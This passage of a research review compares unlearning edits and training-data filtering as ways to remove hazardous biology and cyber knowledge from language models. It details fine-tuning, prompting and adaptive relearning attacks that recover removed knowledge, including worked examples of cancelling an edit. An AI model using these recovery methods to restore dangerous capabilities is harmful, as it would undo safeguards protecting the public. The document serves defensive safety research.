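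The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models stayed substantially more resistant than the unfiltered one, while earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a low-rank edit to a finished model that uses LoRA adapters in six layers to make activations on forget text perpendicular to the original ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon made circuit breaking ineffective, but it restored none of the knowledge missing from the filtered models. This comparison is consistent with both the argument about rank and the fourth view, because a filtered model has no edit of any rank to undo.

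Later studies found a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. For models with 1.8 billion weights, document filtering raised the loss on medical text as much as a 30-fold cut in training compute would have, while token filtering raised it as much as a 7,000-fold cut.

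They also fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss matched that of an unfiltered model. Overcoming token removal took 13 times as many tokens as reversing RMU, but overcoming document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. By this measure, filtering out medical documents gave little more protection than RMU, a conventional edit. As models grew, the attack needed a smaller share of the original training compute for every method, and RMU weakened fastest.

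In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on filtered data, they took one gradient ascent step on medical documents the filter had removed. The table gives results for models with about a billion weights. Changes in general loss are relative to an unfiltered model, and lower is better.

| Method | Medical tokens needed to match the unfiltered model | Change in general loss |
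|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | +0.01 |

After suppression, the attack needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone but still only about 0.01% of the pretraining tokens. This ratio grew with model size, from three at 113 million weights. However, Glarou and Jaggi compared gradient ascent during pretraining with RMU afterwards, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of method. They also found that suppression was harder to reverse when it began 60% of the way through pretraining than when it began at the start, which complicates the idea that a model must never begin to learn the material. The late start did more damage to retained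 abilities in their larger models, though.

Document filtering was overcome here with 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a short book and less than 1/3,000 of what O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. But the result here is based on average loss on medical papers, while theirs is based on WMDP questions, which require specific facts. A model can lower its average loss by picking up the style and common vocabulary of journal articles, which an unfiltered model trained on web pages may not know well either. Matching that model's loss therefore doesn't show that an attacker has restored the missing knowledge. Neither study used Deeb and Roger's independent facts, which would more cleanly separate restored knowledge from familiarity with style and vocabulary.

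### The case for editing anyway

Retraining is expensive, and developers often learn what they should have removed only after training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a faulty filter may also go unnoticed until the end of a long training run, when the only remedy is to start again. An edit such as RepSelect takes minutes, and a developer can test it, discard it and try another.

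Defenders of selective edits can also object that the evidence against editing comes mostly from unselective methods. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and wrong answers, and Lee and colleagues' demonstration used training on outputs. None of these methods avoids the high-variance directions that fine-tuning restores first. RepSelect avoids them, and fine-tuning recovered little of the biology knowledge that RepSelect had removed. Linear algebra doesn't support the case against editing either, since a projection edit can erase information that nobody can calculate from the edited matrix.

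This reply weakens the claim that editing must fail, but it doesn't establish that selective edits are as durable as filtering, because Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect only with other edits. The layered unlearning results are also a reason for caution, since accuracy that had been close to guessing rose by ten points under a different kind of attack.

Neither approach works well for tendencies. RepSelect reduced harmful answers about animal abuse only slightly. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text from the training data did not consistently make models harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for behaviour that a model can piece together from ordinary text.

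Editing can also add protection that filtering can't. O'Brien and colleagues gave models biology questions along with the abstracts containing the answers. The filtered models hadn't learned the facts but could use them when the abstracts supplied them, so they answered well, while models with circuit breaking did not. Combining the two defences also improved resistance to example questions in the prompt. When the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every defence failed.

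### Access through prompts

Users who can only send prompts can't change the weights, so they can't reverse an edit themselves, even if a small weight change would do it. The developer can also screen questions and answers, monitor accounts and withdraw a faulty model. An edit that fine-tuning would reverse in minutes may therefore still be a useful safeguard if prompts can't elicit the knowledge it targets.

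Prompts alone can often recover knowledge that an edit was meant to remove. Five example questions were enough to undo NPO in Sondej and colleagues' tests, and Deeb and Roger cite hand-written prompts that defeated RMU after many automated attacks had failed. A developer can't try every prompt, so resistance to a sample of them is weak evidence that the edit will withstand the rest. Deeb and Roger concede that removing facts from the weights is a stricter standard than necessary when users can only prompt the model, but it is easier to test. If fine-tuning can't recover the held-out facts, prompts probably can't either. O'Brien and colleagues likewise suggest that resistance to fine-tuning could help developers argue that a closed model lacks a dangerous ability.

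A developer who can't meet that standard would need to show that the model still doesn't answer held-out questions under the strongest prompting available, including worked examples and adversarial text. If the model can search the web, the test must also cover material it finds there. A filtered model's ability to use information supplied to it is an advantage for some uses. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users a filtered model with access to a restricted database, and give everyone else the same model without that access.

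### Access through a fine-tuning service

Companies that fine-tune models for customers keep the weights but let the customers choose the training data. Reversibility matters a great deal here because customers may undo an edit without meaning to. A hospital or law firm that trains a model on its own documents has no reason to look for hazardous knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues' Wikipedia test suggests that such training can disable circuit breaking.

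Screening customers' data for dangerous content offers limited protection for the same reason. Restricting customers to small LoRA adapters wouldn't solve the problem either, because LoRA restored forgotten names faster than full fine-tuning in the TOFU experiments.

The developer would need to show that the knowledge stays out of reach after the largest training job the service allows, both when the training text is unrelated and when it is harmless text from neighbouring subjects. A useful comparison is a model that never learned the material and receives the same training. Because the developer keeps control of the trained models, it could also test each customer's model before making it available and reapply the edit where necessary. This makes a reversible edit more acceptable than it would be in a public release, but only if the test includes attacks that reveal hidden knowledge.

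### Downloadable weights

Once weights are public, an attacker can use any method for any length of time. Filters that run alongside the model offer no protection, because users can switch them off. The release is also permanent. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, after testers found that it flattered users excessively, but can't recall its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

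Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the attack sufficiently difficult. An edit is easier to reverse if the knowledge is still in the weights, because fine-tuning on a little related or even harmless text may be enough to recover it. If the knowledge is missing, the attacker must supply it in the training data.

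This difference matters more than the number of training steps. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand at very little extra cost. Good data may be harder to get. Building the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and genuinely hazardous material would probably require scarcer expertise. Nobody has established how much of this material an attacker would need.

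A developer who relies on unlearning for an open release would therefore need evidence of whether the strongest attack that independent testers can devise recovers held-out facts. Deeb and Roger define a good unlearning method as one that minimises the attacker's best result rather than the average. In their own tests, RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, failed once they searched widely enough over learning rates and training lengths. The attacks should include LoRA and full fine-tuning, using both questions and ordinary text. The developer should also compare the results with those for a filtered model, to show how much of any recovery is new learning. The original weights must also stay private, since an attacker can use any unedited version that is already public.

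### What developers and officials have said

In 2025 and 2026, published advice on open-weight models favoured filtering training data over unlearning, with reservations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences because users can't reactivate an ability the model never learned. It also recommends other protections, partly because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it.

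Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute helped write both *Deep Ignorance* and Casper and colleagues' paper, but these are research publications and don't commit the government to a policy. Both papers treat filtering as a promising part of a wider set of safeguards, and Casper and colleagues list better unlearning among the open problems.

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had tested the result. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and they think success may depend on how a developer does the filtering. Outsiders can't judge that without the details developers have left out.

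Developers of biological models have relied more openly on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, exclude viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes, and those for ESM3-open, a protein model, exclude many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had tested how well this safeguard resists fine-tuning in such models. The study used protein models of several sizes, trained on filtered data, to measure how much compute an attacker would need to restore the missing ability.

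## Where the views part: number of directions, choice of directions and strength of attack

A developer who edits a finished model has to decide how many directions to change, which ones, and how strong an attack the edit should withstand. Published experiments don't settle these choices, because most changed several things at once. RepSelect, for example, moves an edit into low-variance directions and also raises its effective rank, so either change or both could explain its success.

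### Comparisons that hold a number fixed

Xiao and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the number of directions from the effect of which directions are chosen. They hid either the K leading directions, the next K in the ranking or K random ones from MCU's unlearning loss. Accuracy before the attack helps interpret these controls.

| Forget set | Hidden directions | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
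|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber, K = 32 | Leading | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| WMDP-Cyber, K = 32 | Next in ranking | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| WMDP-Cyber, K = 32 | Random | 19.9% | 37.6% |
| WMDP-Bio, K = 8 | Leading | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, K = 8 | Next in ranking | 22.5% | 29.3% |
| WMDP-Bio, K = 8 | Random | 21.6% | 29.7% |

On the cybersecurity questions, hiding the leading directions gave the highest accuracy before the attack and the lowest after it. The biology comparison is easier to interpret because the three models started at nearly the same accuracy, but the gain was only about three points, which is less than one question on the held-out set of about 29 (a fifth of 144). Changing K between 4 and 32 also changed the biology score by up to two points. The cybersecurity gap of five to six points is therefore better evidence.

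These controls fix the number of directions excluded from the loss, not the rank of the edit. Excluding 32 of the 4,096 output directions leaves 4,064, so any of the three edits could have had a very high rank. The controls show that the choice of directions matters, but they don't rule out an effect of rank.

A second comparison, by Xiao and colleagues, does limit the rank. It covers full fine-tuning and LoRA at four ranks from 8 to 64. In every case, most of the change was in high-variance directions, and these also recovered the most. This held for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP breaking. If higher rank alone protected an edit, the pattern should have weakened as the limit rose, but they report no such trend.

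However, a rank of 64 is only 1.6% of the maximum for a 4,096-wide matrix. Full fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank of an update, but the update can have a low effective rank anyway, as Iofinova and Alistarh found for single facts. The comparison may therefore not include any edit spread evenly over thousands of directions. It also measures activations, and the results could differ for a model's held-out answers.

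### Methods that keep an edit in a few forget directions

Two methods from 2026 take nearly the opposite approach to RepSelect. They focus the edit on a few directions that the forget set uses heavily, and their developers call the results robust.

*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) edits image classifiers and image generators. At a chosen layer, it finds the k directions along which the forget activations vary most and marks the range that most of these activations occupy along each one. Training can freely change the layer's response inside these ranges. A penalty discourages changes just outside them, changes along all other directions, and shifts that would affect every input equally.

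The penalty uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose an edit changes an output by 2x − y, and in a protected region x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 3. The change is at least 2 − 3 = −1 and at most 4 − 0 = 4. The penalty is the sum of the squares of these extremes, 17, which is an upper bound on the squared change anywhere in the region. Keeping the penalty small limits the change for every input in the region, including those that weren't in the training data.

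This guarantee limits damage to other abilities but, as Miksa and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't cover removal. They tested removal with three attacks that search for prompts or input embeddings that make Stable Diffusion generate nudity again. The success rate was 3.2% without an attack and 37.9%, 16.8% and 13.7% with them. None of these attacks changes the model's weights, and the main experiments included no fine-tuning attack, so they provide no evidence about relearning.

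ReGLU applies a similar idea to language models. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, choose the starting directions of a LoRA edit by scoring each output direction as

(1 − β) × (mean square on forget text) − β × (mean square on retain text),

where β is between 0 and 1. They start the edit in the r directions with the highest scores, where r is the adapter's rank. During training, a penalty keeps the edit's output away from the main directions of the retain set.

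Suppose one direction has a mean square of 100 on both sets, and another has 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text. With β = 0.5, the scores are 0 and 1.5, so ReGLU picks the second direction, which is more specific to the forget set. With β = 0.3, the value that gave the best results, the scores are 40 and 2.5, so it picks the first. ReGLU can therefore start in high-variance directions that both sets share, which RepSelect suppresses most, although ReGLU's training penalty then discourages their use.

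On Zephyr-7B, ReGLU with gradient difference lowered average accuracy on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions from 54.6% to 35.1%, while gradient difference alone lowered it to 47.7%. Raising the rank from 8 to 16 lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 30.5% to 27.9%, and a rank of 32 gave 28.4%. These scores measure forgetting before any attack, and the main experiments include no relearning attack. In the paper, "robust" refers to how well the method unlearns.

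So neither method is a counterexample to the findings on high-variance directions. Testing ReGLU with a relearning attack would be useful to developers, but it might not settle whether rank or direction matters more. If ReGLU's edit stays in high-variance directions, both explanations imply that it will be easy to reverse, because its rank is at most 32 in each matrix.

### Varying rank, overlap and size separately

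To decide between the explanations, researchers need to test edits for which the predictions differ. They could take two bands of 50 input directions in the same layers, one with the highest variance on the forget set and one with low variance. In each band, they would build edits of rank 1 and rank 50, the maximum for 50 directions, with equal singular values so that the effective rank matches the actual rank.

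| Edit | Recovery expected if rank decides | Recovery expected if directions decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, high-variance band | High | High |
| Rank 50, high-variance band | Low | High |
| Rank 1, low-variance band | High | Low |
| Rank 50, low-variance band | Low | Low |

Results for the two middle rows would settle the disagreement, but published relearning experiments provide little evidence about them. Sondej and colleagues compared bands by confining RepSelect's update to one at a time, but they didn't vary the rank within each band.

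Edit length is harder to control. An edit in the low-variance band has to be longer to cause the same forgetting, ten times as long in the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1. Researchers can't equalise both length and forgetting in a single comparison, so they would need to make each edit at several lengths. They could then compare edits of equal length and, separately, edits with equal accuracy before the attack. If the attack recovers a smaller share of the lost accuracy after low-variance edits only when those edits are also longer, length could explain their advantage.

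All the edits would have to meet the same limit on disruption, since damaged models can be hard to retrain for other reasons. A few dozen held-out questions would be too few to reliably detect differences of two or three points, so the experiment would need larger test sets or several forget sets.

### A correction that shares no direction with the edit

Sondej and colleagues give a mathematical argument that an edit is safer if it avoids the directions an attacker uses. Let G be the summed gradient on the forget set for one layer, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and let Vₖ be the space spanned by its first k input directions. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the edit has no component in Vₖ and that the attacker's update is a multiple of G. A single training step on data with the same statistics would produce such an update. The share of the attack's squared length that lies outside Vₖ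 is then

εₖ = (σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, this share is 10/110, or 9%, for k = 1 and 0.9% for k = 2. They conclude that only this share of the attack can interfere with the edit.

They extend the argument to attackers who use a LoRA adapter of rank k or less. They assume that training steers such an adapter towards the highest-variance directions, so its entire update lies in Vₖ and does not overlap with the edit. Their own measurements give this assumption little support. On Llama 3.2 3B, a LoRA adapter put 13% to 16% of the analysed part of its update into the top 50 of 400 directions, compared with 12.5% for an even spread. Full fine-tuning put 17% to 27% there.

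The formula for εₖ is correct. The weak point is the claim that updates with different input directions can't interfere with each other.

**Example C.** With the inputs from example A, aᵢ = 3v + zᵢ, the edit W − usᵀ removes u from every fact, where s = z₁ + … + z₁₀₀₀. As in the earlier comparison of edit lengths, adding uvᵀ/3 returns it:

(W − usᵀ + uvᵀ/3)aᵢ = Waᵢ − u + u = Waᵢ.

The vectors s and v are perpendicular, so the edit and the attack share no input direction. The attack still cancels the edit's effect on all 1,000 inputs, so separate directions don't guarantee robustness. The edit remains unchanged in the matrix, much as LUNAR's did when further training led the model to bypass it.

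Example C doesn't quite meet the proposition's assumptions. When every output needs the same correction, G has only one input direction, the average input 3v + s/1000. The edit affects the facts only through its small component along that input. Under the strict assumptions, the developer would have to remove this component, which would leave no forgetting to reverse. But the component makes up only 0.01% of the edit's squared length, so a measurement of overlap would barely register it.

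Real RepSelect edits don't meet the strict assumption either, because the method shrinks the leading directions but doesn't remove them. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 6% of the analysed part of RepSelect's update was in the top 50 directions, compared with 34% for the attacker. This large difference in where the weights changed doesn't show which part of the edit causes the forgetting.

Researchers could test this on a RepSelect model after an ordinary fine-tuning attack. They would split the attack's weight change into a part along the edit's main input directions and a part perpendicular to them, then add each part separately to the unlearned model. If the perpendicular part alone restored held-out answers, avoiding the attacker's directions would not have prevented reversal. If only the part along the edit's directions restored them, the reasoning behind Proposition 1 would hold in practice.

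### Varied outputs and held-out facts

The attack in example C works because the edit subtracted the same vector from every fact's output. Suppose the developer instead assigns the facts at random to q equal groups and subtracts a different unit vector from each group's outputs, with the vectors perpendicular to one another. The edit still acts through the z directions. A correction along v adds the same vector to every output, so restoring any part of one group's missing vector adds an error to the other groups. The best such correction adds the average of the missing vectors, which removes 1/q of the squared error.

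| Groups | Rank of the edit | Squared error that a correction along v can remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The last row is the edit from example B. Even ten output directions block nine tenths of the repair, so in this layer a modest rank provides most of the protection. That protection depends on the outputs varying in a way the attacker can't predict from the inputs.

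Related facts usually have more in common than randomly grouped facts. Suppose the inputs in each group also share their own direction, so that aᵢ = 3v₁ + zᵢ in the first group, 3v₂ + zᵢ in the second and so on. One example from a group then restores nine tenths of what the edit removed from every other fact in that group, so an attacker can largely undo the rank-10 edit with ten well-chosen examples. Questions about the same virus probably resemble such a group, because they use similar words and need similar answers.

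An attacker who trains on all 1,000 facts can restore every output after any of these edits, so researchers can only distinguish the edits by testing recovery on held-out facts. A random split usually leaves some facts from each group in the attacker's data. Holding out whole subjects as well would show whether recovery depends on features specific to a subject or on features common to the entire forget set. Researchers could run both tests on two edits with the same input directions and equal initial forgetting, where one edit changes all outputs along a single direction and the other changes them along many. Based on Example C, recovery should be much greater after the single-direction edit.

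### An adaptive attack weaker than an ordinary one

Security researchers generally expect a defence to withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows how the defence works. Sondej and colleagues tested one such attack on RepSelect. Their attacker estimates which directions RepSelect suppresses, then suppresses the same directions in its own updates to concentrate its training where the edit was made. For each attack, the table shows the highest average per-token probability of the held-out answers over ten epochs.

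| Model and forget set | Before attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WMDP-Bio | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| Llama, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.138 | 0.178 |
| Qwen, WMDP-Bio | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Qwen, animal abuse | 0.090 | 0.102 | 0.183 |

The adaptive attack recovered less in every case. Sondej and colleagues conclude that knowing the defence gives an attacker no advantage, but the results support only the narrower conclusion that this particular use of the knowledge didn't help.

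The attack barely affected models with other kinds of unlearning either. It raised the biology score of a Llama model unlearned with NPO from 0.136 to 0.137, while ordinary fine-tuning brought it to 0.148 in a separate run. NPO leaves the knowledge in the weights, since five examples in a prompt could bring it out. Because the attack failed to recover knowledge that was still there, its failure against RepSelect is weak evidence that RepSelect removed the knowledge.

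The attack was also weak on models that had not undergone unlearning. It raised the original Llama model's score for harmful answers about animal abuse only from 0.156 to 0.165, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised the RepSelect model's score from 0.128 to 0.178.

The recovery law suggests that this happens because the attacker gives up the high-variance directions, where fine-tuning works fastest. Example C shows that giving them up may be unnecessary, since a correction along a shared direction can cancel an edit made elsewhere.

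A second adaptive attack removed the 512 leading directions entirely from the attacker's updates and was run with three step sizes, the largest of which destroyed the model. The attack raised RepSelect's biology score from 2.0% to 2.7%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Like the first attack, it is limited because it rules out the directions in which fine-tuning is most effective.

Xiao and colleagues tested MCU with a different kind of adaptive attack, which trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. An attacker who had the original model would have no need to attack the unlearned one, but the attack is a useful diagnostic because it provides a training signal in every layer. The attack restored a model unlearned by gradient ascent to 58.6% on WMDP-Cyber, slightly above the original model's 57.6%, so it can recover hidden knowledge.

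The same attack reached 28.7% on WMDP-Cyber and 28.0% on WMDP-Bio against the combination of MLP breaking, CIR and MCU. This is better evidence of robustness than RepSelect's adaptive tests, because the attack had succeeded against another method. But ordinary fine-tuning reached 31.6% on WMDP-Cyber and 26.4% on WMDP-Bio. It did better on WMDP-Cyber even though the other attack used the original model's activations, so neither attack alone gives a safe estimate of what an attacker could recover.

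### Attack length, data and tuning

The published attacks differ greatly in length. Sondej and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs and set the learning rate so that recovery levelled off within that time. Xiao and colleagues used 100 epochs on the WMDP questions and 30 on the dates of historical events. Both report the best result from any point in the attack, so overtraining doesn't make an attack look weaker. The MCU results, however, are averages over several neighbouring epochs, which lowers any brief peak.

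A score that appears to have leveled off may still be rising slowly. Suppose that, in the recovery law, cσ² is 1 per epoch for one direction and 0.01 for another. After ten epochs, the attack has restored almost all of the first direction and 9.5% of the second. The second is then gaining less than one percentage point per epoch, which could look like a plateau on a graph, but it would reach 63% after 100 epochs. The low scores for CIR with MCU after 100 epochs suggest that longer training doesn't always restore held-out facts, but RepSelect's main experiments don't include a comparable test.

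The attacks differ even more in the amount of data. The attack on RepSelect's biology unlearning used 282 short sentences, probably fewer than 300,000 training tokens even when repeated ten times. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 305 million tokens of biology papers, roughly a thousand times as many. Their data could have taught the models some of the tested facts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a determined attacker would have access to far more related text than the RepSelect experiments allowed.

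Recovery depends on which facts the attacker has as well as how many. The attacker had half of the biology questions in the RepSelect experiments and four fifths in the MCU experiments. In the single-layer examples with inputs v + 3zᵢ, giving the attacker more facts always increased recovery on the rest. A developer who wants to know how well an edit resists a well-informed attacker should therefore report recovery for several amounts of data.

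Tuning gave the defence an advantage in the RepSelect experiments. Each unlearning method had 30 trials to find settings that minimised the score after the fine-tuning attack, but the attack's settings had no similar search against each finished model. This setup treats all the unlearning methods equally, so it is reasonable for ranking them. It is less suitable for estimating the worst case, because a real attacker can tune the attack to the finished model.

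To settle how strong the attack must be, the developer would first hand over a finished model, and independent testers would then search for the attack that recovers the most. They would choose its settings on one group of held-out facts and report the result on another, so that a lucky setting couldn't inflate the score. They would also increase the training time and the amount of data until further increases made no difference.

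Two comparison models would make the result easier to interpret. The first would contain knowledge that an edit is known to have hidden but not removed, such as the birthdays that Deeb and Roger placed in the first half of a model's layers. If an attack can't recover that knowledge, its failure on other models is weak evidence of removal. The second would never have learned the material, so attacking it would show how much the attack itself teaches. If the attack succeeds on the first model, but the edited model scores no higher than the second when both are attacked, the developer has good evidence that the edit removed the knowledge, at least for attackers with similar data.
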